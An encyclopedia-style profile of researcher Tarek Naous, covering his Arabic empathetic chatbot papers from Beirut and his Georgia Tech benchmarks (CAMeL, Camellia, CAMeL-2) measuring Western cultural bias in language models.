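# Tarek Naous: Arabic language technology in Beirut and research on culture in language models at Georgia Tech

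## Education, career and Arabic chatbot research in Beirut

Tarek Naous is a machine learning researcher who trained as an engineer in Beirut and then did doctoral research at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta. He works on language models, programs that can write or analyse text because they have been trained to predict words in large amounts of it. His best-known studies measure how far these models favour Western names, foods and places when they work in Arabic. Earlier, at the American University of Beirut (AUB), he and his colleagues built the first Arabic chatbot designed to respond to people's feelings.

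### Career and collaborators

Naous finished a bachelor's degree in communications and electronics engineering at Beirut Arab University in June 2020, then began a master's in electrical and computer engineering at the American University of Beirut (AUB). According to his speaker biography, Underline's *Tarek Naous*, he was also a research assistant in AUB's Machine Intelligence Development (MIND) Lab. He worked with Hazem Hajj, a professor who co-wrote all of his chatbot papers. A news post, AUB MIND Lab's *Paper Abstract* (2020), previewed the first of these papers in October of that year. On a web page from his first year at Georgia Tech, Naous also mentions an undated period as a visiting researcher at Qatar University.

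At Georgia Tech he began a PhD in machine learning in the group of Wei Xu, an associate professor who works on language models and text generation. As of January 2026, Naous's website described him as a fourth-year student, so he started in about autumn 2022. In August 2024 he received the Best Social Impact Award at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society. The award was for the paper that introduced CAMeL, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items for comparing models) for Western bias in Arabic. He spent the summer of 2025 as an intern at Microsoft Research in Redmond, working on models that simulate users.

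As of November 2026, Naous's page in the ACL Anthology, the society's online archive, lists 13 papers, ten of them with Xu. Alan Ritter is a co-author of seven of those ten, but Naous's own site names only Xu as the person he works with. Xu's list of lab members names Ritter as co-adviser of four other doctoral students but not of Naous. Michael J. Ryan is a co-author of four of the 13 papers and Anton Lavrouk of three. On a 2026 study of misinformation, Naous is listed last of nine authors, a position usually given to whoever led or supervised the work.

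His earliest publications had little to do with language. He and various co-authors surveyed antenna designs for detecting breast cancer, analysed radiation from the gradual roll-out of 5G networks, and used machine learning to help design a type of waveguide antenna. In a 2022 paper at a leading computer vision conference, he, Srinjay Sarkar, Abubakar Abid and James Zou proposed clustering data points by segmenting an image of their plot.

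### The 2020 chatbot

In 2020 most Arabic chatbots followed hand-written rules or looked up stored replies. ArabChat, from 2014, matched patterns in the user's question, and BOTTA, from 2016, retrieved answers in Egyptian dialect. Both approaches work tolerably on narrow subjects but fail in open conversation, because nobody can write a rule or store a reply for everything a person might say. A program that composes its own replies needs examples of conversation to train on, and for Arabic these hardly existed. Although Arabic has many speakers, it was a low-resource language for this task, meaning that little text, labelled data or software was available for training models.

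Naous, Hokayem and Hajj (2020), in *Empathy-driven Arabic Conversational Chatbot*, worked around the shortage by translating EmpatheticDialogues, an English collection of 24,850 conversations. Its creators had paid online workers to pick an emotion and describe a time they had felt it, while a partner replied with sympathy or congratulations. Using Google's translation service, the AUB team obtained about 36,000 pairs, each containing a speaker's remark and an empathetic reply.

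To check the result, they tested whether 100 random samples made sense in Arabic, even if the translation was inaccurate, and found that six did not. (The paper's conclusion gives the success rate as 96 per cent, which does not match that count.) Idioms and slang caused most of the errors. For example, one speaker's plans for a new home had "turned out to be a blast", but in the Arabic version they turned out to be an explosion. If the rate held throughout, about 2,000 of the pairs would not make sense, though a sample of 100 is too small for a precise estimate. That is probably tolerable for training, but the check was lenient, since a reply could pass even if few Arabic speakers would ever say it.

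The chatbot had an encoder, which turned the user's sentence into a series of numerical states, and a decoder, which used those states to produce the reply one token at a time. Tokens are the words or pieces of words into which a model splits text. Because Arabic attaches articles, prepositions and pronouns to its words, splitting these off cut the vocabulary from about 47,000 tokens to about 13,000. Both the encoder and the decoder used long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which process a sequence in order and keep a running memory of what came before.

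A mechanism called attention linked the two halves. Before producing reply token $j$, the model gave every encoder state $h_i$ a score $e_{ji}$ for its relevance at that moment, turned the scores into weights that add up to one, and took the weighted average:

$$\alpha_{ji}=\frac{\exp(e_{ji})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{jk})},\qquad c_j=\sum_i \alpha_{ji}h_i$$

The model then used the average $c_j$ in choosing the next token. Without attention, the encoder would have to compress the whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers. Naous and his co-authors chose this older design over the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, because they had far less data than transformers need.

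They measured the outcome in two automatic ways. Perplexity shows how uncertain a model is about the true reply. For a reply of $N$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_N$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i)\right)$$

where $P(w_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 38.6 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were picking among 38.6 equally likely tokens. BLEU, a score that researchers devised for machine translation, measures how much of the model's wording also occurs in a human reply:

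$$\mathrm{BLEU}=BP\cdot\exp\left(\sum_n w_n\log p_n\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the model's runs of $n$ tokens that also appear in the human reply, the $w_n$ are weights, and $BP$ is a penalty for replies that are too short. BLEU scores usually range from 0 to 100. BLEU is poorly suited to conversation because a kind and sensible reply may share no words with the human one.

The team tried three versions, which represented each token by 100, 300 or 500 numbers. The largest did best, with a perplexity of 38.6 and a BLEU score of 0.5, compared with 53.5 and 0.11 for the smallest. The best English systems of the time had reached a perplexity of about 10.

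Fifty Arabic speakers then rated sample replies from 0 to 5. They gave the best version 3.70 for empathy, 3.16 for relevance and 3.92 for fluency. That version used beam search, which extends several likely sentences in parallel and keeps the most probable. When the same model instead sampled each token at random according to its probability, empathy fell to 2.40. The method of choosing words therefore mattered about as much as the size of the model. However, beam search kept producing stock phrases, especially an exclamation of delight followed by "you must be very proud".

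### Starting from AraBERT

The obvious remedy was more Arabic conversational data, but none was available. A year later the group drew on what AraBERT had learned from general Arabic text. Wissam Antoun, Fady Baly and Hajj had released this transformer in 2020. Its pre-training, the first round of training on a very large general text collection, had used 24 gigabytes of Arabic. A pre-trained model can then be fine-tuned, which means training it further on a smaller set for one task. But AraBERT was built to analyse text and had no decoder for writing it.

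Naous, Antoun and colleagues (2021), in *Empathetic BERT2BERT Conversational Model*, used a method that Google researchers had published for English the year before. They copied AraBERT's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, into both the encoder and the decoder of a new model. Only the attention weights linking the two started from random values. They then fine-tuned the model on 90 per cent of the 36,628 translated pairs, using a single graphics processor. To generate a reply, the model drew each token at random from the few most likely candidates. This was meant to avoid both the stock phrases that beam search produces and the nonsense that unrestricted sampling produces.

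The new model reached a perplexity of 17.0 and a BLEU score of 5.58. The same design without AraBERT's weights scored 159.8 and 0.1, far worse than the old LSTM, which supports the 2020 decision to avoid transformers. The team also used a different software library for each version, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Naous and his colleagues built a third system by adding a label for the speaker's emotion, one of six such as joy or fear, to the start of each sentence given to the LSTM model. For new sentences, a fine-tuned copy of AraBERT predicted the label. The labels lowered the LSTM's perplexity from 38.6 to 24.1 and raised BLEU to 3.16. That drop in perplexity is about two-thirds of the drop to 17.0 achieved by the model that started from AraBERT's weights. The comparison may not be exact, because perplexities are strictly comparable only between models that split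 text into the same tokens, and a model that inherits AraBERT's weights normally inherits its vocabulary too.

The figures for the plain LSTM, 38.6 and 0.5, are exactly the same as in 2020, although the 2020 paper used 10 per cent of the data for testing and the 2021 paper used 5 per cent. Retraining on a new split would almost certainly have changed them slightly, so they look like the old results carried over. This matters little for perplexity, where the gap is wide, but more for the human ratings.

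### How much the ratings improved

In the 2021 survey, 85 native speakers scored replies on the same three scales. Empathy appeared to rise from 2.04 for the baseline to 4.0, but the same baseline scores are in the 2020 paper, and they belong to a different model from the one with the perplexity of 38.6.

| Survey | Model | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, 50 raters | LSTM, size 500, beam search | 3.70 | 3.16 | 3.92 |
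| 2020, 50 raters | LSTM, size 500, random sampling | 2.40 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| 2020, 50 raters | LSTM, size 100, random sampling | 2.04 | 1.68 | 2.44 |
| 2021, 85 raters | LSTM "baseline" | 2.04 | 1.68 | 2.44 |
| 2021, 85 raters | LSTM with emotion label | 2.81 | 2.18 | 3.28 |
| 2021, 85 raters | Model started from AraBERT | 4.0 | 3.59 | 4.30 |

Two groups rating a year apart would be unlikely to produce the same three averages to two decimal places. Most likely, the 2021 table repeats the 2020 row for the smallest model with random sampling. Naous and colleagues write that the 85 raters saw replies from all three systems, so perhaps somebody copied the wrong line into the table. A baseline with random sampling is defensible because the new model also samples, but the fair choice would then be the size-500 model, whose perplexity appears in the same paper.

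Measured against the best system of 2020, the gain shrinks to 0.30 for empathy, 0.43 for relevance and 0.38 for fluency. It would be a mistake to put much weight on those figures either, because the two surveys had different raters, who may have been stricter or more generous. There is some sign that the second group was stricter. It gave the LSTM with emotion labels 2.81 for empathy, well below the 3.70 that the first group had given a plain LSTM with worse automatic scores. (A different way of choosing words could also explain this.)

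The safest comparison is between the two systems whose scores were new in 2021. On a five-point scale, the model initialized from AraBERT scored higher than the LSTM with emotion labels by 1.19 points for empathy, 1.41 for relevance and 1.02 for fluency. This is a solid improvement, though roughly half to three-quarters as large as the published table suggests.

The published examples illustrate these scores. When a user said they had caught the coronavirus, the model said it was very sorry and asked if they were all right. When another remembered a Christmas without presents, it offered sympathy but then asked whether that had been their favourite birthday.

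### Small talk and dialect

Neither chatbot could handle ordinary small talk. The 2021 model replied that it loved pets when asked its name, and that it was glad to hear that when asked how it was. Every training pair began with someone expressing a feeling, so the model gave an emotional answer to everything. AraBERT's weights could not help because they came from news articles, which contain no chat. Naous and colleagues had seen the same problem in 2020 and expected that training first on general Arabic conversation would fix it, but no such dataset was available in 2021.

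Dialect was the harder problem. Arabic news uses Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language that schools teach across the region, while people talk to each other in dialects that differ from it and from one another. Naous worked on dialects in a third paper, with Zahraa Bassyouni, Bassel Moussi, Hajj, Wassim El Hajj and Khaled Shaban. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for response_generation* dates it to 2022. The method still starts from an existing model but adds a round of self-supervised pre-training, which uses raw text without human labels. This makes sense for dialects because raw text is much easier to collect than matched pairs of messages and replies.

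### What later researchers made of the translated data

The translated dataset remained the only Arabic collection of its kind for more than five years. In *AEConvs*, Alkhathlan and Mirza (2026) set out to replace it. They hired 85 freelance writers, all native speakers, to converse in pairs, with one describing an event or a feeling and the other responding. After cleaning, 4,120 conversations remained, about a sixth as many as in the English original of the translated dataset.

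Alkhathlan and Mirza criticize the older data for literal translation. In one example they cite, something "scared the hell out of" a speaker, and the Arabic version says that hell is afraid of the speaker. The AUB team had already found this fault in its own sample, and the newer paper does not give a new count of how common it is. The two also argue that even a flawless translation would carry over Western ways of expressing distress and offering comfort, and that a model trained on it would treat those ways as universal. The 2020 check could not have detected this, because it tested only whether a conversation made sense.

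It is still unclear how much difference native data makes. Alkhathlan and Mirza fine-tuned two Arabic language models, AceGPT-chat and Jais-chat, on their conversations, and three evaluators found the replies more empathetic than before. In one example, the fine-tuned AceGPT-chat comforted the speaker by saying that everything happens at the right time according to God's plan. But the fine-tuned models were compared only with the original models, not with copies trained on the translated pairs. The experiment therefore shows that 4,120 good conversations help, but not whether they help more than 36,628 translated pairs would have. The writers were also told to avoid dialect, and to avoid religion as a controversial topic, which makes the new conversations more formal, and perhaps more guarded, than the way most Arabic speakers would console a friend.

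## Tests of Western bias in Arabic and Asian languages

At Georgia Tech, Naous turned from building Arabic systems to testing how well language models suit Arabic speakers. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the CAMeL benchmark, which compares how models treat Arab and Western entities, meaning named or culture-linked things such as people's names, dishes and towns. The title refers to a failure in which models suggested alcoholic drinks even when an Arabic sentence mentioned Islamic prayer, although "going for a drink" in the Arab world usually means coffee or tea. The figures below come from the version presented at ACL in 2024, which tested models that are now several generations old.

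### How CAMeL works

CAMeL consists of 20,368 Arab and Western entities and 628 Arabic prompts with a blank where an entity belongs. The entities are people's names, dishes, drinks, clothing, cities, authors, places of worship and football clubs. For cities, authors and clubs, the team could rely on Wikidata, a public database that links them to countries. "Western" here means Western Europe and North America.

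Wikidata had too few Arabic entries for most of the other types, so the team searched a large collection of Arabic web pages for phrases such as "sister named" and took up to two words that followed. This produced 5,000 to 10,000 candidates per type, most of them useless, but it avoided using a language model to choose items for a test of language models. Two students, both native Arabic speakers, then sorted the candidates into Arab, Western, other foreign, not specific to a culture, and not an entity. Their agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.927 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

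The lists are narrower than one might expect from the total of 20,368 entities. Western cities account for 11,436 of them, while there are only 142 drinks and 119 items of clothing. This imbalance does not tilt the main scores towards the West, because the tests draw samples of 50 entities instead of using whole lists, but the clothing results are based on very few words. The sorting is also crude in places. Mosques count as Arab and churches as Western, so a church in Beirut does not fit well in either category.

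The team made the prompts from Twitter posts, replacing the entity that a user had mentioned with a blank. In 250 prompts, the context calls for an Arab entity. In one, for example, the writer praises their own Arab cooking and says what they made today. About 69 per cent of these 250 are in dialect, which the Beirut chatbots had lacked. The other 378 prompts are neutral, such as a complaint about a horrible meal, and either an Arab or a Western entity would fit.

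### Stories, names and sentiment

Naous and his co-authors tested 16 models, some in several sizes or versions, though not every model took every test. In the first test, they asked models to write a story in Arabic about a character with a given name, and compared the adjectives in stories about Arab and Western names. Their measure was the odds ratio:

$$\mathrm{OR}(x)=\frac{\text{odds of adjective } x \text{ in Western-name stories}}{\text{odds of adjective } x \text{ in Arab-name stories}}$$

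If "poor" appeared 10 times for every 1,000 other adjectives in the Western stories and 40 times in the Arab ones, its odds ratio would be 0.25. The team examined the 50 adjectives with the highest ratios and the 50 with the lowest, and picked out those that fit known stereotypes. Words for poverty and tradition were more common in the Arab stories, and words for likeability and high status were more common in the Western ones. "Wealthy" was typical of Western men but not of Western women. Many Arab characters were born into a "poor and modest family".

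The researchers looked only at the extremes, so the test shows which words separate the two groups of stories but not what share of stories contain them. Still, the pattern recurred across models, and the requests differed only in the name.

The second test was named entity recognition (NER), the task of marking the names of people, places and other entities in a text. The team filled the blanks in the Arab-context prompts with 50 Arab and then 50 Western entities, which gave about 5,700 sentences of each kind for names and places. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of marked items that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of real items that the model found:

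$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 combines precision and recall, so a model with a precision of 90 per cent and a recall of 60 per cent scores 72. Most models scored higher on Western entities, by about 5 points for people's names and up to 20 for places. The gap is striking because every sentence had an Arab setting. Even in a sentence about beautiful Arab cities, most models recognized a Western town more reliably than an Arab one.

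The third test used the same method to examine how models classify a sentence's sentiment as positive, negative or neutral. Swapping one dish or name for another should not change the answer. Overall accuracy was almost the same for both sets, but nearly all the models made more false negative predictions when the sentence contained an Arab entity. Naous and colleagues interpret this as a wrongful association of Arab entities with negative feeling. They found no clear difference in false positives.

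### The Cultural Bias Score

Text infilling tests most directly whether a model can use an Arab context. It measures which entity a model finds likeliest in a blank. The team summarized the results as a Cultural Bias Score (CBS), the percentage of Arab–Western pairs in which the model finds the Western entity likelier. For a prompt $t$, with Arab entities $a_1,\dots,a_N$ and Western entities $b_1,\dots,b_M$ of the same type, it is

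$$\mathrm{CBS}=\frac{100}{N\times M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\left[P(b_j\mid t)>P(a_i\mid t)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The team averages the result over prompts and then over entity types.

Suppose that, for the prompt about Arab cooking, a model gives kabsa a probability of 0.03, maqluba 0.005, lasagne 0.02, risotto 0.008 and meatloaf 0.001. The two Arab and three Western dishes make six pairs. The Western dish has the higher probability in two of them, lasagne with maqluba and risotto with maqluba, so the CBS is 33 per cent.

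An ideal model would score close to 0 on the 250 prompts that call for an Arab entity. The models' averages ran from about 45 to 63 per cent, which the paper gives as 40 to 65. GPT-4 has no score because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate one.

| Model | Training languages | CBS, Arab context | CBS, neutral context |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraGPT2 (large) | Arabic | 45.5 | 46.1 |
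| ARBERT | Arabic | 46.4 | 48.2 |
| AraBERT (large) | Arabic | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| CAMeLBERT | Arabic | 57.1 | 60.3 |
| JAIS | Arabic and English | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| XLM-R (large) | many | 54.0 | 55.8 |
| AceGPT | many, then more Arabic | 60.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | many | 62.5 | 60.9 |
| BLOOM | many | 63.5 | 61.7 |

A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, and 15 of the 22 model versions with a score are within five points of that. Eight scored below 50 per cent, which means they favoured Arab entities slightly more often than not. "Western bias" is a fair description of BLOOM, GPT-3.5 and AceGPT, but for most of the others the clearer finding is that they failed to adapt to the context. The neutral prompts support this reading, since adding an Arab context lowered ARBERT's score by less than two points and raised the scores of GPT-3.5 and BLOOM.

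Models that averaged near 50 per cent had strong preferences in individual categories that cancelled out, so they were not merely guessing. ARBERT scored 32 on men's names and 65 on places of worship. The large version of XLM-R scored 84 on places of worship, which means it usually gave a church a higher probability than a mosque in prompts written for mosques. AceGPT did comparatively well on places of worship, at 40, but scored 85 on authors.

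Models trained only on Arabic also showed Western bias, which surprised the researchers. The 11 Arabic-only versions had an average bias score of 50.8, compared with 54.8 for the 11 others. This fits the researchers' conclusion that multilingual models are more Western-biased, but the difference is modest, and CAMeLBERT, an Arabic-only model, did worse than several multilingual ones. The Arabic-only models are probably biased partly because Arabic training text contains much Western material. Naous and Xu later built a second benchmark, CAMeL-2, to investigate the causes.

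Naous and colleagues also tried adding text to the start of the prompts. A few Arab entities given as examples lowered most models' scores, while a label meaning "Arab" had little effect.

### Default culture and the limits of entity tests

The neutral prompts have no ideal score. In the paper's ethics statement, Naous and colleagues argue that the right default culture depends largely on the user's background and preferences. For example, an Arabic speaker who lives outside the Arab world may want answers that fit the culture where they live. Naous and colleagues add that current models default to Western culture when the context is neutral. The paper's scores support this for GPT-3.5 and BLOOM but not for models such as AraGPT2, which scored below 50.

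Naous and his co-authors state several limits. The story test looked only at adjectives, and CAMeL covers only Arabic. CAMeL also treats Arab culture as a single category, so a model that offered a Moroccan dish in an Iraqi context would get full marks. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), models did substantially better on prompts about Egypt than about Iraq, a difference that a single Arab category would hide.

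*Computational Orientalism* (Shahid, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that counting entities misses bias in how a text explains the Middle East. It draws on Edward Said's argument that Western scholarship treated the region as a passive object in need of outside interpretation. A model might blame a Middle Eastern conflict on "tribal loyalties" and a similar Western one on "governance failure". It could do so without misplacing a single dish or name, so CAMeL would not detect the difference. Shahid describes CAMeL as a test of stereotyped descriptions, which is true only of its story test, but the objection applies equally to text infilling.

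Shahid's measurements are weaker than the argument. They cover 280 English conversations with GPT-4 and Falcon3-7B, a small model from Abu Dhabi. A single language model scored the conversations from 0 to 3 on seven features of Orientalist writing. GPT-4 averaged 1.73 and Falcon 2.18, and both came close to the maximum for treating Western analytical frameworks as universal. The scores were not formally compared with human ratings, and the two models differ greatly in size, so the study provides little evidence about whether regional models are better or worse. It does establish that a good CBS would not be enough to call a model free of Western bias.

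### Camellia: nine Asian languages

The CAMeL results did not show whether the problem was specific to Arabic. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. It covers six Asian cultures, counting the last four languages as one Indian culture. The benchmark has 19,530 entities and 2,173 contexts from social media, with an English translation of each. Native speakers spent a year on the work, and two people independently labelled the entities in each language.

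The team dropped clothing as an entity type because traditional dress is everyday wear in Pakistan but mostly for special occasions in China and Japan. For sports clubs, they used cricket in India and Pakistan and football elsewhere. Wikidata's Korean, Chinese and Japanese first names were largely out of date, so they used official name statistics for Korea and China and a popular name generator for Japan. "Western" this time covers Europe and North America, including Mexico, but not Australia, New Zealand or South America.

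The researchers tested the models Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, Aya Expanse and Gemma 3. In contexts that called for an Asian entity, the CBS was mostly between 30 and 40 per cent, which is better than chance but well above the 0 to 5 per cent they expected of a good model. Scores varied widely by type of entity, from about 5 per cent for food in Chinese and Urdu to nearly 75 per cent for authors in Vietnamese and Japanese. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. As in Arabic, scores were only slightly higher in neutral contexts, which suggests that the models made little use of context.

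The Arabic and Asian-language scores are not comparable, so they cannot show whether models are less biased in Asian languages. The Asian tests used newer models and a different method for entities that a model splits into several tokens. CAMeL averages over the tokens, while Camellia multiplies their probabilities. The product shrinks with each extra token, which penalizes long entities. This would lower the CBS in Chinese, where Western names spelled out by sound tend to be long, and raise it in English, where Asian names often split into several tokens. The scores were higher in English, generally 40 to 70 per cent. Naous and colleagues suggest that this is because English training text rarely mentions Asian entities. Both the training text and the scoring method may contribute.

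The sentiment pattern found in Arabic did not recur. Llama and Gemma generally linked Western entities with negative sentiment, and Qwen often linked Asian ones with positive sentiment, especially in the Indian languages. The direction of this bias evidently depends on the model as well as the language.

The last task was extractive question answering, in which a model answers a question by picking words out of a passage. Each passage mentioned an entity only implicitly, and the researchers again swapped Asian and Western entities. The table shows accuracy on Asian entities minus accuracy on Western ones, in percentage points.

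| Language | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 | Aya Expanse | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −1.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 | −1.4 |
| Japanese | 7.6 | 18.9 | 8.8 | 16.4 |
| Korean | 9.7 | 16.5 | 13.9 | 7.9 |
| Vietnamese | −13.5 | −14.3 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Urdu | −4.7 | −5.0 | 0.1 | 21.1 |
| Hindi | 10.1 | 3.6 | 11.5 | 6.8 |
| Malayalam | 13.2 | 4.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Marathi | 11.1 | 1.7 | 12.6 | 3.5 |
| Gujarati | 14.4 | 6.0 | 12.9 | 6.5 |

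In 30 of the 36 cases, the models did better on the Asian entities, the reverse of CAMeL's NER result for Arabic. The clearest exceptions are Llama and Qwen in Vietnamese. On the English translations, most gaps were below six points, although Qwen was 12 points better on Pakistani entities than on Western ones. The two tasks differ slightly, which may explain part of the contrast with Arabic. Still, these results count against the idea that models handle Western entities better in every non-Western language.

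### Newer models in Arabic

More recent studies of Arabic use other measures, so they cannot show how much the CBS has changed since 2024. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, gave CAMeL's 378 neutral prompts to GPT-4o and had GPT-5 judge the answers. GPT-5 labelled 327 of them as having no cultural leaning, 33 as leaning Middle Eastern and 17 as leaning Western. This suggests that GPT-4o did not usually default to Western culture in Arabic, but the counts depend on which model judges the answers. GLM4 labelled 374 of the same answers as having no leaning. These results also do not cover the prompts that call for an Arab entity, on which the older models had failed most clearly.

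The best evidence on newer models concerns advice and opinions instead of entities. For *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers in five Arab countries to rate how appropriate six models' answers to 1,623 sensitive questions were for an Arabic-speaking audience. They collected 29,214 ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. Google's Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.84 and GPT-5 averaged 3.55. Fanar 2.0, an Arabic-centred model that several of the researchers had helped to build, averaged 3.83.

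Raters cited a secular or Western framing in 28 per cent of their explanations for Gemini's low scores, 33 per cent for GPT-5's and 6 per cent for Fanar's. Fanar's most common fault was factual or scriptural error, such as misquoted verses and invented sayings of the Prophet. Western bias therefore persists in these models, though it now appears more in an answer's stance than in factual errors.

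The bias is also much easier to shift than the CAMeL results suggest. When Altinisik and colleagues added an instruction to answer in line with Arabic values, Gemini's score rose from 3.92 to 4.57 and GPT-5's from 3.62 to 4.15. An automatic rater trained on the human ratings produced these scores. In the CAMeL tests, adding only an "Arab" label had barely changed the results of the older models, most of which had not been trained to follow instructions. Asking the same questions in English lowered Gemini's score to 3.26.

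A high score on this test means agreement with widely shared Arab norms, which not every Arabic speaker wants from a model. Raters gave each of the 50 most disputed answers both a 1 and a 5, usually with coherent reasons for each score. Most often, one rater wanted an explicit Arab-Islamic position and another wanted an even-handed account. This disagreement is good evidence for Naous's view that the right default depends on the user, and it means that no single score can measure how well a model serves Arabic speakers as a whole.

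## Where the bias comes from and what reduces it

The first explanation for these results was that Arabic training text contains too much about the West. Naous and colleagues tested this in the CAMeL paper by comparing six Arabic text collections commonly used for pre-training: two of local news, one of international news, Arabic Wikipedia, a general web crawl and 60 million tweets.

On each collection they trained a 4-gram model, which predicts a word from the three before it simply by counting:

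$$P(w_4\mid w_1w_2w_3)=\frac{\mathrm{count}(w_1w_2w_3w_4)}{\mathrm{count}(w_1w_2w_3)}$$

Such a model contains only its counts, so its Cultural Bias Score (CBS) reflects the text fairly directly. On the prompts that call for an Arab entity, Wikipedia produced the most Western-leaning model, followed by international news and the web crawl. Local news and tweets produced the least Western-leaning models. Many articles in the Arabic edition of Wikipedia are about Western subjects, though developers often treat Wikipedia as one of their best sources. The web crawl may lean West because much web text is machine-translated, often from English.

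The method is crude. A three-word window often misses the part of the sentence that signals an Arab setting. The models also gave a probability of zero to any phrase absent from their training text, and the CBS formula counts a tie between two zeros as no preference for the West. A collection could therefore score low simply because it contained few of the tested phrases. Naous and his co-authors wrote only that Western content "could be" a main contributor. They did not train a full language model on tweets or local news to see whether its bias fell.

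### The same entities in Arabic and English

A year later, *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) revised this explanation. Its benchmark, CAMeL-2, has every item in both Arabic and English, so researchers can separate a model's trouble with Arab culture from its trouble with the Arabic language. CAMeL-2 contains 367 contexts and 58,086 entities, nearly three times as many entities as CAMeL. Naous and Xu increased the number of Arab places from 1,061 in CAMeL to 23,765 by adding places from OpenStreetMap, a public map database.

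The contexts are 250 Arab-context prompts from CAMeL and 117 longer posts that mention the entity only indirectly, such as one about a sheikh who receives a delegation from a town and promises to solve its problems. Naous and Xu used the longer posts for extractive question answering. The answer is already in the passage, so the model only has to recognize which word is the town and needs little other knowledge about it.

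The table shows the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, in per cent. The last two columns give its accuracy on Western entities minus its accuracy on Arab ones, in percentage points.

| Type of entity | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Western lead in Arabic | Western lead in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 14.9 | 1.3 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 14.0 | −0.7 |
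| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 10.4 | 3.3 |
| Men's names | 75.4 | 76.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Food | 84.1 | 84.7 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Places of worship | 82.5 | 83.0 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Authors | 92.6 | 90.3 | −2.3 | 0.2 |
| Drinks | 82.7 | 78.2 | −4.5 | −1.4 |

Naous and Xu conclude that models are "consistently better" at recognizing Western entities in Arabic, which is too strong for this task. Across Llama, Aya and AceGPT, scores were higher for Western entities in 15 of 24 comparisons, and only places and women's names showed a large Western lead in all three models. Llama did better on Arab drinks and authors. The claim fits named entity recognition better, where XLM-R scored higher on Western entities in all eight categories, by 27 points for places.

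The gaps were much smaller in English, partly because of a ceiling effect. Llama was right about 98.6 per cent of Arab places and 99.9 per cent of Western ones in English. Its error rate was still about 13 times as high for Arab places as for Western ones, compared with about four times as high in Arabic. But the absolute gap matters more to users, and an error rate of 1.4 per cent is far less troublesome than one of 19 per cent.

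The CBS was lower in English too, at 15 to 30 per cent for names and places, but it stayed high for food and drink in both languages. (Camellia, with its different scoring method, later found the reverse for Asian languages.)

### Names that are also ordinary words

To find out what makes an entity difficult, Naous and Xu counted how often each one occurs in mC4, a public collection of web text. Accuracy was highest for entities that occurred roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times. Models did badly on very rare names and dishes, as expected if they had too little training data on Arab culture. But a lack of data alone would not explain why accuracy also dropped for entities that occurred more than a million times. This drop was much steeper in Arabic than in English.

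Many of the very frequent entities are also ordinary words, an instance of what linguists call polysemy, where one word has several meanings. The name of the dish makloube is also the Arabic adjective for "flipped". In one example, a model found makloube in an English sentence but missed it in the Arabic version. When Naous and Xu replaced it with lasagne, the model found the dish in both versions. Arabic has no capital letters, which usually distinguish English names such as Mark from ordinary words.

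Naous and Xu measured this difference by looking at the grammatical roles that common entity words play in real sentences. If $p_i$ is the share of a word's occurrences in role $i$ (noun, adjective, verb or other), its entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

A word that is always a noun scores 0 bits, and one that is a noun half the time and an adjective the other half scores 1 bit. The Arabic entities scored 0.799 bits, while English entities scored 0.267 without capital letters and 0.104 with them.

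They then took the 100 most frequent places in each Arab country and used a dictionary to find those whose names are also ordinary words. The largest models were only about 70 per cent accurate on these places, while most of them were near 90 per cent on the others. In countries where many place names are ordinary Arabic words, Llama's accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. It did best on the Comoros, where place names come from the Comorian language. Accuracy on Western places was near 90 per cent for every country, because a foreign name written in Arabic letters rarely means anything else.

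Languages that share the Arabic script may add to the confusion. The name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane matches a Farsi word for "weight". Models did worse on names of Arab places and dishes that occur often in Farsi, Urdu, Pashto, Kurdish or Tajik text. The effect was smaller for people's names, perhaps because speakers of those languages use the same names. But Naous and Xu did not control for how often each name occurs in Arabic. A word that is common in Farsi may also be common in Arabic, so it is hard to tell how much the other languages matter.

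The last proposed cause is the way models split text into tokens. Developers usually build a vocabulary by merging the letter sequences that occur together most often. A larger Arabic vocabulary has room for more whole words, so a common word like "flipped" is likely to become a single token. The dish's name then gets the same token as the adjective, and the model can tell them apart only by the surrounding words. Models did worst on place names that formed one token, especially those with more than one meaning, and better on names split into several. The problem was clearest in ARBERT, which has 93,000 Arabic tokens, while models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies did best.

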